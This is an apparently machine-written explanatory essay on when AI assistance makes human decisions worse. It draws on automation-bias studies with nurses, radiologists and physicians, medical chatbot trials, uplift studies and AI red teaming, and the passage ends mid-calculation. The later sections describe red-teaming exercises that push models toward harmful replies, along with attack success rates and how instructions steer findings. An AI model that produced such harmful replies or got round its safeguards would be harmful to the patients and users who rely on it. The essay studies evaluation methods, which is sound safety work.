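# Searching for Situations in Which AI Assistance Makes Human Decisions Worse

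## What does it mean to test a human–AI team for harm?

A human–AI team is one or more people who make decisions with the help of an AI system. For example, a doctor might look at a risk score before choosing a treatment, or a loan officer might look at a predicted chance of default before deciding on a loan. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which the AI supplies predictions or explanations and the person makes the final decision.

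Developers mostly test the AI by itself. They give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and count how many it gets right. This score is the AI-alone baseline. Two other measurements require human participants. The human-alone baseline is how well comparable people decide on the same cases without the AI. Joint performance is how well people decide with the AI's help, judged by their decisions rather than their speed or how much they like the tool.

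In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) collected all three for the same 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Workers from an online platform answered some questions alone and others while chatting with one of two language models, GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some workers had to try each question alone before turning to the chatbot. The chatbot's help turned 54% of their wrong answers into right ones, but it also turned 10% of their right answers into wrong ones.

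The same tool helps and harms, and the harm may be concentrated in particular situations that testers can search for. A harmful context is a combination of case, AI output, interface and working conditions in which people decide worse with the AI than without it. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes how engineers there produced such contexts by showing nursing students misleading predictions about patients. Nuclear risk analysts have long used a related idea, the error-forcing context, which is a combination of plant conditions and human factors that makes an unsafe action by operators much more likely.

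### Worse than what?

"Worse" can mean worse than the person alone, or worse than the better of the person and the AI working separately. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use "human augmentation" for a team that outperforms the person alone and "human–AI synergy" for a team that outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. Other authors call synergy complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) expresses it using three error measures over one set of cases: L_H for the human, L_AI for the AI and L_HAI for the team. Complementarity requires L_HAI to be smaller than both L_H and L_AI, while augmentation requires only that it be smaller than L_H.

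A team that does worse than the person alone must also do worse than the better of the person and the AI, but a team can do worse than the better of the two and still beat the person alone. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's predictions 69%. The AI improved their decisions by 14 percentage points, but the team was still 4 points worse than the AI alone. The same researchers ran a bird-identification task with an AI of the same accuracy, and there the team beat both, with 81% for people, 73% for the AI and 90% together. The hotel pattern is more common. Across the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis, teams on average beat the unaided person but not the better of the two.

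A context is harmful when the human–AI team fails the person-alone test. This is the weaker standard, and Steyvers and Kumar treat it as the least anyone should expect of AI assistance. They also object, fairly, that if the AI is more accurate than the person, the person can pass by always following the AI, and then it is unclear why the person is there. The hotel figures give a reason to ask this. But that question is about whether to automate the decision, and in much of medicine, law and aviation, institutions have already decided that a person will make it. They still have to decide whether that person should have the AI, and for this the unaided person is the right comparison.

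### A discharge assistant

Suppose an emergency department installs an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and recommends either sending the patient home or keeping them in, but the doctor decides. An error is sending home someone who should have stayed, or keeping someone who could safely have left.

In 95% of cases, the assistant lowers the doctors' error rate from 10% to 6%. In the other 5% (say, older patients whose serious illness produces only mild symptoms), it raises the error rate from 12% to 45%.

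Write c for a context and P(c) for the share of decisions that fall in it. The conditional effect is then

D(c) = performance with AI in context c − performance without AI in context c

and the average effect is the sum of P(c) × D(c) over all contexts. The unaided side of the subtraction uses the same cases and the same working conditions, with the AI switched off. If performance means the share of correct decisions, a negative D(c) marks a harmful context.

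| Context | P(c) | Error without AI | Error with AI | D(c) | Errors per 10,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary cases | 95% | 10% | 6% | +4 points | 950 → 570 |
| Misleading cases | 5% | 12% | 45% | −33 points | 60 → 225 |
| All cases | 100% | 10.1% | about 8.0% | about +2.1 points | 1,010 → 795 |

A manager who looks only at the bottom row sees a fifth fewer errors and concludes that the purchase was a success. But 500 of every 10,000 patients now face nearly four times their former risk of a wrong decision. With these effects, the average would still show a benefit until the misleading cases grew from 5% of patients to almost 11%.

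The table also counts all errors equally, though emergency departments have good reason not to. The assistant prevents 380 errors among the ordinary cases and adds 165 among the misleading ones. If an added error does more than about 2.3 times as much damage as a prevented one, the assistant does net harm even though the error rate falls. That ratio is plausible when a prevented error would have meant an unnecessary night in hospital and an added one means a heart attack at home. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the engineers behind the nursing experiment, makes the general point that frequent small benefits can be accompanied by rare catastrophes, and that one average score mixes the two.

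Splitting the cases in two can still leave harm hidden, because each D(c) is an average over all the cases c covers. The ordinary cases gain 4 points overall, but they could include a group, 2% of all patients, whose doctors became 30 points less accurate, provided that the remaining ordinary cases gained about 4.7. The table doesn't rule this out, so someone has to suspect that the group exists and divide the cases accordingly to find it.

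Contexts can be split until each contains a single decision. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm at that level, as a case where a person who decided correctly alone would have decided wrongly with the system. D(c) subtracts these harmful decisions from the corrected ones, so a context with a clearly positive D(c) may still contain many harmful ones. Nobody can observe a doctor making the same decision for the first time both with and without the AI, so estimating harm decision by decision requires assumptions about what would have happened. Estimating D(c) requires only two comparable groups of doctors and enough cases of the same kind.

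The single-decision view suggests that harm is more likely in cases that people already handle well, because there are more right answers to spoil. In *ChatBench*, 54% of wrong answers were corrected and 10% of right ones were spoiled. If those rates applied to everyone regardless of skill, which they surely would not exactly, people who alone were right less than about 84% of the time would gain on balance, and people who were right more often would lose.

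### What a test of the model leaves out

It is tempting to think that a thorough enough test of the assistant would expose the misleading cases without the trouble and cost of recruiting doctors. Such a test does show where the assistant errs. It cannot supply D(c), and a little algebra shows why. Within one context, let a be the share of cases in which the assistant's recommendation is right. Let r be the share of correct decisions that doctors make when the recommendation is right, and s the share when it is wrong. Let h be their accuracy without any assistant. Then

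D(c) = a × r + (1 − a) × s − h

Testing the model alone yields a. The other three quantities describe people.

Suppose that the assistant is right in half of the misleading cases, and that doctors decide correctly 95% of the time when it is right but catch only 15% of its mistakes. Their accuracy is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 55%, which is the 45% error rate in the table. Unaided, they would have been right 88% of the time, so D(c) is −33 points. In a second department, where doctors catch 80% of the same assistant's mistakes, accuracy is 87.5% and the harm almost disappears. In a third, doctors catch only 15% of the mistakes, but they find these patients so hard to assess that they would have been right only 40% of the time unaided. The assistant improves their accuracy by 15 points, even though testing the model alone would give the same 50% accuracy in all three departments.

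Chang and colleagues found evidence that the gap is large. Across questions, the accuracy of the model working alone had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. Some of the mismatch is noise, because few people answered each question, but the researchers calculated that noise alone would have left a correlation of about 0.9. The model's accuracy had a correlation of only about 0.27 with how much the AI improved people's accuracy, the quantity closest to D(c). Even a formula fitted to both the human-alone and AI-alone baselines predicted joint performance only moderately well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.63 in the two versions of the experiment. Testing the person and the model separately is therefore a poor substitute for testing them together.

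Part of the reason is that the model's answers change once people are involved. The researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o answered correctly in all 50 solo trials but that people using it got wrong. The model had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of those conversations. In 43% it gave no clear answer and in 21% a wrong one, often because the person had asked a related but different question or left out something essential. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle vague questions better. Still, a benchmark that always supplies the full question cannot measure what happens when users leave out important details.

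Hospital studies can have the same gap. Epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarizes a comparison at six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system. Over 46,912 visits, triage nurses predicted whether a patient would be admitted with 81.6% accuracy, and a machine-learning model did so with 85.4% accuracy. These figures are baselines for nurses alone and the model alone, measured on real patients at a scale few laboratory experiments reach. A hospital cannot learn from them how well its nurses would predict with the model's output on the screen, or for which patients that output would mislead them.

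In one arrangement, a tester can get close to the answer without observing people and AI together. The systems that Straitouri and colleagues study give the person a short list of possible answers and require a choice from it. If the correct answer is missing from the list, a person who would have found it alone is certain to fail. The researchers assume that removing wrong options never makes a person do worse as long as the correct answer is on the list. Under that assumption, the only harmed decisions are those where the list omits a correct answer the person would have chosen alone. A tester can count these from the lists and people's unaided answers, though no experiment can fully verify the assumption. The method works because the person cannot overrule the system. The emergency doctor can, so a tester would need to find out how the doctor uses that power.

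### Red teaming and uplift studies

Evaluators already have one practice for finding failures and another for measuring how AI affects people's performance. The first, red teaming, is a deliberate search for ways a system fails, by people or programs trying to make it fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to war games, starting with a Prussian tabletop game of 1812 in which red pieces stood for the enemy, then through American Cold War simulations to the National Security Agency, which began using red teams against its own classified systems in the 1980s. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a "structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". That definition concerns flaws in the AI system, so it doesn't clearly cover a doctor who accepts bad advice.

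An uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without AI on the same tasks. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risk, safety researchers often give one group AI tools and the other only basic internet access. The second group serves as a human-alone baseline only if its members don't use commercial chatbots after hours, and the standard warns that they might.

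The word "uplift" is awkward here because it presumes that performance goes up. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) prefers "treatment effect", which can be positive, negative or zero. It also notes that an average effect near zero may include large losses for some groups, and that finding them takes far more participants than most trials have. It estimates that a trial big enough to detect a moderate average effect may have only a 10% chance of detecting a plausible difference in that effect between novices and experts. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports an experiment with this limitation, in which five people, with and without AI agents, tried to reproduce the results of 20 scientific papers. The agents helped on average, but the sample was too small to show whether they helped in some fields and not in others.

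## When has AI assistance made decisions worse?

A trial that samples cases at random will rarely include enough cases in which the AI is misleading to show harm. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, engineers at Ohio State University, therefore chose their cases deliberately. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses and gave each the records of ten past intensive-care patients. An AI early-warning tool was very accurate for some of these patients and badly misleading for others. Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) describes the study as one of the largest experiments of its kind.

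Every participant saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details. The screen could also show a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations in which the AI marked the relevant data, both, or neither. Participants rated how concerned they were about the patient, on a scale of 1 to 10 according to the researchers' article, or 0 to 10 according to Ohio State University's release. A good rating was high for emergency patients and low for the rest.

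The researchers write in AI Frontiers that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

Losses can exceed 100% because they are measured as a percentage of the gap between the ratings that nurses without AI gave emergencies and those they gave other patients. Suppose that unaided nurses rate the average emergency 7 and the average safe patient 4, a gap of 3 points. If the AI pushes an emergency patient's rating up to 8.8, that is a 60% improvement. If it pushes the rating down to 4, the loss is 100%, and the nurse is no more worried about this patient than about someone in no danger. At a loss of 120%, the rating is 3.4, lower than a typical safe patient's. The percentages therefore measure changes in ratings, not in the number of mistakes. In the worst cases, the AI eliminated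 the gap between emergencies and other patients, and sometimes slightly reversed it.

Nurses working alone could easily assess some of the patients the algorithm had trouble with. The harm occurred when participants saw a misleading prediction for one of these patients. They mistook emergencies for safe patients and safe patients for emergencies. Adding annotations made no significant difference, even though the marked data sometimes contradicted the prediction. The prediction was a solid red bar, and Rayo said that it "swept everything else away". Annotations without a prediction helped and harmed in the same pattern, but to a lesser degree.

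The researchers' follow-up analyses suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. (Software developers in a trial by the nonprofit METR similarly believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.) The researchers conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patients, and that laziness or deliberate delegation doesn't explain the result. That is hard to establish from ratings, because someone who copies the red bar may give the same number as someone who interprets the vital signs differently after seeing it.

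The experiment has other limits. Most participants were students, and only 12 were licensed nurses. The ten patients had to cover the whole range of AI performance, so the extreme figures must come from very few of them. Participants also rated their concern rather than deciding whether to call a doctor.

### How Joint Activity Testing picks its cases

The engineers' method, Joint Activity Testing, measures how people and machine perform together as the challenge increases, according to Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*. The tester plots joint performance against difficulty and looks for the point where performance collapses, which Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls brittleness. The engineers hope the shape of the curve will show how the team would cope with harder, untested cases.

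Under this method, testers should test people and AI together on cases where the AI excels, cases where it struggles and cases where it fails. They should report the results for each group of cases separately.

In their last rule, the engineers argue that patching the failures a test exposes won't be enough to make a system safe, because any test misses some vulnerabilities and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather use the findings to help professionals notice when the AI has gone wrong and recover from it. That seems right, but a developer who learns that a tool overlooks a slowly rising heart rate should fix that too.

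The rules call for including cases where the AI does badly, but don't explain how to find them. This is fairly easy with past patients and a percentage prediction, because a tester can sort the patients by how wrong the prediction was. It is harder with a chatbot, because its answers have no such scale. The experiment also kept working conditions more or less fixed, and a curve based on one kind of difficulty does little to predict problems caused by another.

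### When the AI knows the answer and the user doesn't get it

AI assistance can do harm even when the model is good at the task. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine having the symptoms in one or two of ten everyday medical scenarios. Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance, and four others had listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

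The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when they worked alone with the full text of the scenario. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

On average, chatbot users did no better or worse than the control group at choosing what care to seek, and most people in every group chose wrongly. The chatbots therefore harmed people's understanding of what might be wrong with them, but not their choice of care. The control group could use the internet, so the comparison is with ordinary searching rather than relying on memory.

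In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models, but in under 35% of users' final answers. The model alone scored roughly 60 percentage points higher than people using it. About 26 of those points were lost before the model gave its advice and at least 34 afterwards.

The first loss had a lot to do with what people typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. The models could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

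The second loss came when users chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Recruiting 1,298 people takes time and money, so developers would like to have a second model play the user. Bean and colleagues also tried this, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real people.

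The simulation's average was too high and, more seriously, it was poor at identifying the scenarios in which real people failed. Its results were only weakly related to real people's results for the choice of care, and unrelated for naming conditions. The simulated patients also behaved too much alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right care or none did. A standard set of medical exam questions was no better as a guide to how people would perform. On some topics, models scored above 80% while the people using them scored below 20%.

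All this happened between August and October 2024, and today's models are far stronger. They may ask for the missing symptoms, which would help with the first loss. Bean and colleagues reasonably say it is unclear whether better models would close or widen the gap.

### Wrong advice and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. A person who follows bad advice with no means of checking it is not showing automation bias.

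*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial held in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were given the real recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

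Physicians offered error-free chatbot advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These scores cover six cases, only three of which had planted errors. If the whole loss came from those three, it averaged about 28 points per case. Consulting the chatbot was optional, but about 70% of physicians in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

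This is good evidence that a course on AI doesn't make physicians immune, but no group worked unaided, so it isn't evidence that the physicians would have done better without the chatbot.

The best-known experiment on mammograms has the same gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. The researchers wrote the suggested grades themselves, but the radiologists believed they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

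| Radiologists | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This clearly fits the definition of automation bias, since the radiologists could see the mammogram on the screen. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got most of these cases wrong. The inexperienced ones graded only one mammogram in five correctly. It is hard to believe they would have done that badly by themselves, so the wrong suggestions almost certainly did harm. The study had no unaided group, so we don't know how much.

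A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does have the right comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. Among cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% unaided and 39% with the AI, a conditional effect of −32 percentage points. The AI's only error on these images was failing to flag the cancer, and readers who would have found it alone missed it.

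*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, summarizes another experiment with an unaided baseline. In a simulated diagnostic task, correct AI advice made 223 health professionals much more likely to decide correctly, but incorrect advice made them much less accurate than they were without AI.

Bad advice from people can make decisions worse too. Sánchez also describes an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. But an AI system can advise on far more of a hospital's patients than any one colleague can, so its mistakes can affect more of them.

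Sánchez objects that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a radiologist would see from a system in clinical use. That is fair for mammography, but the same review describes another tool that had high error rates in clinical use. Hundreds of American hospitals were using a sepsis warning model before anyone tested it independently. When researchers tested it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. They tested only the model, so their results don't show how its errors affected doctors' decisions.

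### Trials that found benefit or no effect

The largest trials suggest that AI assistance improves decisions. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

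The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings and include those that the readers missed. If the AI's failures to flag cancers were causing many more misses than its prompts prevented, interval cancers should have become more common. They were slightly rarer, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. The uncertainty range includes an increase of up to 18%, so a modest net harm remains possible, but a large one does not. I see no contradiction with the eye-tracking study, because its designers filled the test set with AI mistakes. In a screening program, such cases are rare, and the AI helps to catch a larger number of cancers.

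In a trial with 685 patients, software that highlights suspicious growths during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A later study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland found that their detection rate in colonoscopies performed without the software fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics adopted it. This before-and-after comparison covered only a few months, so a change in the mix of patients could explain the decline. If the decline is real, it would also distort evaluations, because a tool that erodes people's unaided skill will look more helpful each time their performance with it is compared to their performance without it.

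For diagnosis from a full description of a patient, the main result is that AI assistance made little difference. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with or without GPT-4, alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved performance on patient-care tasks.

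Biased advice doesn't always make people do worse than they would without help. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but made no difference to specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. This fits the idea that bad advice does less harm on cases people find hard, because they would already get many of them wrong.

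AI assistance usually helps. In the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 effect sizes from the older experiments, teams scored on average about 0.6 standard deviations above people alone and about 0.2 below the better of the person and the AI. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, emphasizes that teams tend to do worse than the AI alone when they make decisions, and to gain when they create content or formulate problems. These averages don't identify a specific context in which assistance is harmful.

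Sánchez points out that large trials support the benefits of AI assistance, while the evidence of harm comes from small or artificial studies. This is partly because researchers usually plan trials to be big enough to detect a benefit, but seldom to detect a harm. The absence of large trials showing harm is therefore weak evidence of safety.

### When the AI alone is far better than the doctor

Most of these experiments used models that are now old. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a much stronger system, MAI-DxO, which asks questions, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as the results arrive. In simulations of 304 very hard published cases, it reached the expected diagnosis 83% of the time. Physicians with textbooks and online references did so 36% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*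 (2026). On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

With a lead that large, doctors would have to use the system very badly to do worse on average with it than without it. On the hard cases, they would have to get the diagnosis wrong more than half the time when the system had it right. This is more plausible than it sounds, given what happened to Bean and colleagues' participants, but doctors can probably do better.

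A system that is more accurate than doctors overall can still mislead them in particular cases. Suppose that doctors always accepted the system's diagnosis, and that its mistakes were unrelated to which cases doctors find easy. On the hard set, it would correct the doctors in about 53% of cases and mislead them in about 6% (the 17% it gets wrong, times the 36% that doctors get right). On the emergency set, it would correct them in about 42% and mislead them in about 9%. Harm is more frequent in more ordinary cases because doctors get more of them right without help. If the system's mistakes fell mainly on cases that doctors find easy, as some of the algorithm's did in the nurse experiment, the harmful share could reach 17% on the hard set and 20% on the emergency set.

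Anyone would accept those odds if the alternative were the doctor alone and all errors counted equally. Steyvers and Kumar argue for asking what the person's role is, and their argument gets stronger as the AI improves. If a hospital keeps the doctor in charge, a better AI leaves fewer contexts in which its assistance makes decisions worse, but an evaluator who samples cases at random will also take longer to find one.

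A strong system may also remove some causes of harm. MAI-DxO asks its own questions, so it depends less on what a doctor remembers to type. But the simulations tested the system and individual physicians separately, and supplied information on request. Microsoft plans a hospital study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while researchers compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study will show how well the system works with real patients' accounts of their symptoms. It won't measure how well physicians and the system perform together unless the researchers add a group of physicians who see its output.

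### Conditions that recur

The best evidence that AI assistance makes decisions worse comes from wrong advice on cases that people usually get right. The nurses, the breast-screening readers and the 223 health professionals all did worse with such advice than they did unaided. The direction of this effect is about as secure as anything in this literature, but its size is less certain because the experimenters planted the errors or chose cases with many of them. Wrong advice includes missing something as well as giving a false answer, and users may find a miss harder to notice.

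The evidence on partial information is decent but less direct. Bean and colleagues ran a large randomized trial, but their account of what users left out rests on 30 conversations. The *ChatBench* conversations, in which people asked GPT-4o a different question from the one they had to answer, support this account. A cleaner test would add a group who read the model's answer to the full scenario. If that group did well, the problem would mostly be what users type. The problem also affects assistants that aren't chatbots. One that reads hospital records, like the one in the emergency department, can't account for a symptom that nobody wrote down.

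Answering before seeing the AI's advice may reduce the harm from that advice, but it doesn't prevent it. Chang and colleagues made some people answer first, and the chatbot still led them to abandon some right answers. The physicians in Pakistan could have reached a diagnosis before opening the chatbot's, and the wrong advice still lowered their performance as a group. The nurse and mammogram experiments showed the advice while people judged, and neither compared this with showing it afterwards. Many designers assume that people should form their own view first. This is plausible, and Sánchez includes it in a description of healthy reliance, but labels that description a hypothesis.

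*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites earlier work in which people who first saw a correct suggestion relied on the AI more than people who first saw a wrong one. The mammogram experiment began with ten correct suggestions, so its results may partly reflect trust that the researchers had deliberately built up, though a good tool builds the same trust by being right for months.

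Time pressure has the weakest support of the four, although working doctors would probably name it first. The review that describes the 223 professionals reports that people defer more when checking advice is difficult, and hurried people have less time to check. But the physicians in Pakistan all had the same 75 minutes, so that study can't show the effect of time pressure. Parakh and Feigh gave 26 players of a naval battle game 30 seconds for each decision, but all of them had AI advisers, so the experiment can't show whether time pressure made otherwise helpful advice harmful. To find out, a researcher would have to test the same cases under two time limits, with and without AI under each.

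## What do red teaming and uplift studies look for now?

Evaluators rarely run comparisons that would settle the question about time pressure. Red teamers try to get bad outputs from a model, and uplift researchers usually want to know how much people gain from using one. Searching for harmful contexts is currently nobody's main focus, though such a search could borrow a lot from both groups.

### A typical red-teaming exercise

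Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. People carried out the attacks in 38 and software in the other 190.

When people attack a model, the organizer usually states a goal, may suggest tactics and topics, and often lists things participants must not do. The participants then type prompts to the model and flag replies that seem harmful. Some are crowdworkers with no special knowledge, and others are licensed professionals. They may have thirty minutes or two weeks. In a 2022 exercise, Anthropic told participants to "make the AI behave badly" and gave them no examples.

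Suppose a red teamer gets a medical chatbot to say that crushing chest pain can wait until Monday, and logs the reply as a finding for the developer. In such an exercise, the organizer chooses the subject and the red teamer varies the prompts. The organizer then measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a reply judged harmful. No patient reads the reply, so nobody learns whether a patient would have believed it or called an ambulance anyway.

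Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red teamers stop as soon as harmful content appears and rarely check what people could have done with ordinary tools such as a search engine. They worry about criminals who would act on the content, but the objection applies equally to the patient with chest pain.

Even deciding which replies count as bad takes judgment. In their own experiment, Feffer and colleagues had a language model score each reply on a ten-point scale and counted a score of 6 or more as a success. A stricter threshold would have produced a lower success rate from the same replies. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) warns that inconsistent criteria for success make it hard to compare models, attacks and defenses across studies.

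### Has red teaming become too narrow?

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming began as a way to challenge the assumptions behind a plan, and that AI developers have reduced it to a hunt for flaws in a model they have already built. They propose that red teams examine the whole system at seven stages, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. At the design stage, it would ask how users might come to rely on the system too much and how the system conveys its uncertainty. After release, it would compare what users do with what the developers expected them to do.

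For the emergency department's discharge assistant, this would mean finding out what a doctor does with its recommendation at four in the morning, when six patients are waiting. A red teamer can't learn that from the model and a chat window alone.

Interviews with practitioners give the criticism some support. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, spoke to 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. Nineteen worked on single prompts and replies, with no further conversation. Twenty saw red teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. To them, a good search succeeds often, covers a lot of the space and doesn't keep finding the same thing.

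One interviewee wanted to cover "the whole space of possible queries". That is different from covering the situations in which people use the answers, because a prompt doesn't specify who will read the reply, what else is on the screen or how soon the reader has to act.

The interviews probably make red teaming look narrower than it is. The researchers recruited people through public collections of prompts, so they were likely to find people who worked on prompts. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry. Red teams inside companies may do broader work that they don't publish. Feffer and colleagues also found exercises aimed at deployed AI agents, which use tools and take actions, so some red teamers have moved well beyond chat. But these exercises still test what the AI does rather than the decisions a person makes with its help.

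Majumdar and colleagues are right about what red teamers mostly test, but their alternative is not yet a procedure. They list good questions for each stage without saying how a team should generate the situations to examine or measure whether people decide worse in them. They acknowledge that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that somebody still has to build the tools for tracing interactions between a system's parts. They also don't try the framework on a real system in that paper.

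### Instructions steer what red teamers find

The instructions for a red-teaming exercise make some findings more likely than others. To measure this, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions from real exercises and wrote nine versions of each, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only physical harm, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the specific version added a particular poison. A language model wrote 100 attacks from each of the resulting 45 sets, and the researchers sent every attack to five target models, including the attacking model itself, for 22,500 attempts in all.

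The success rates, averaged over the five targets, were as follows.

| Harm named in the instructions | Broad | Intermediate | Specific |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detailed instructions made attacks less successful for two of the harms, but for psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. Against one target, a large and well-guarded model, 13.9% of physical-harm attacks succeeded with the broad instructions and 5.3% with the specific ones. The rate probably fell because naming a poison triggered the model's safeguards.

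Attempts succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined harm explicitly, compared with 18.7% when they didn't. Both results are shaky. The examples and definitions came with the original five sets of instructions, so other differences between those sets could explain the results.

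Most of these differences are a few percentage points, and the attackers were models, which may respond to wording differently from people. But telling the attackers to look for a different kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model did (1.31).

Feffer and colleagues conclude that risk coverage is "a design decision rather than a discovery". This seems right, and it hardly depends on the percentages. If a hospital tells its red team to look for privacy leaks and abusive language, the team will look for those. Finding neither would provide no evidence about whether doctors accept bad discharge advice.

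### In defense of testing the model alone

Model-level red teaming takes little compute and is easy to repeat. The attacking model in that experiment was small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and a developer can save a successful attack and try it on every later version of the model.

Studies with people are much harder to repeat. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. One described reviewers who ask for the same study with another model, which would mean recruiting new participants each time. Another found that a model had started refusing requests it used to accept, because its provider had updated it while the researchers were still planning their experiment.

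The best argument for model-level testing is that it leads to repairs. A developer can retrain a model or block a reply, but can't hire more night staff for a hospital that uses it. Some of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed said fixing vulnerabilities drew them to the work.

The discharge assistant shows how much such a repair can achieve. Suppose that red teamers expose its weakness on the misleading cases, and the developer raises its accuracy there from 50% to 90%. If doctors still decide correctly 95% of the time when it is right and 15% when it is wrong, their accuracy becomes

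0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 87%

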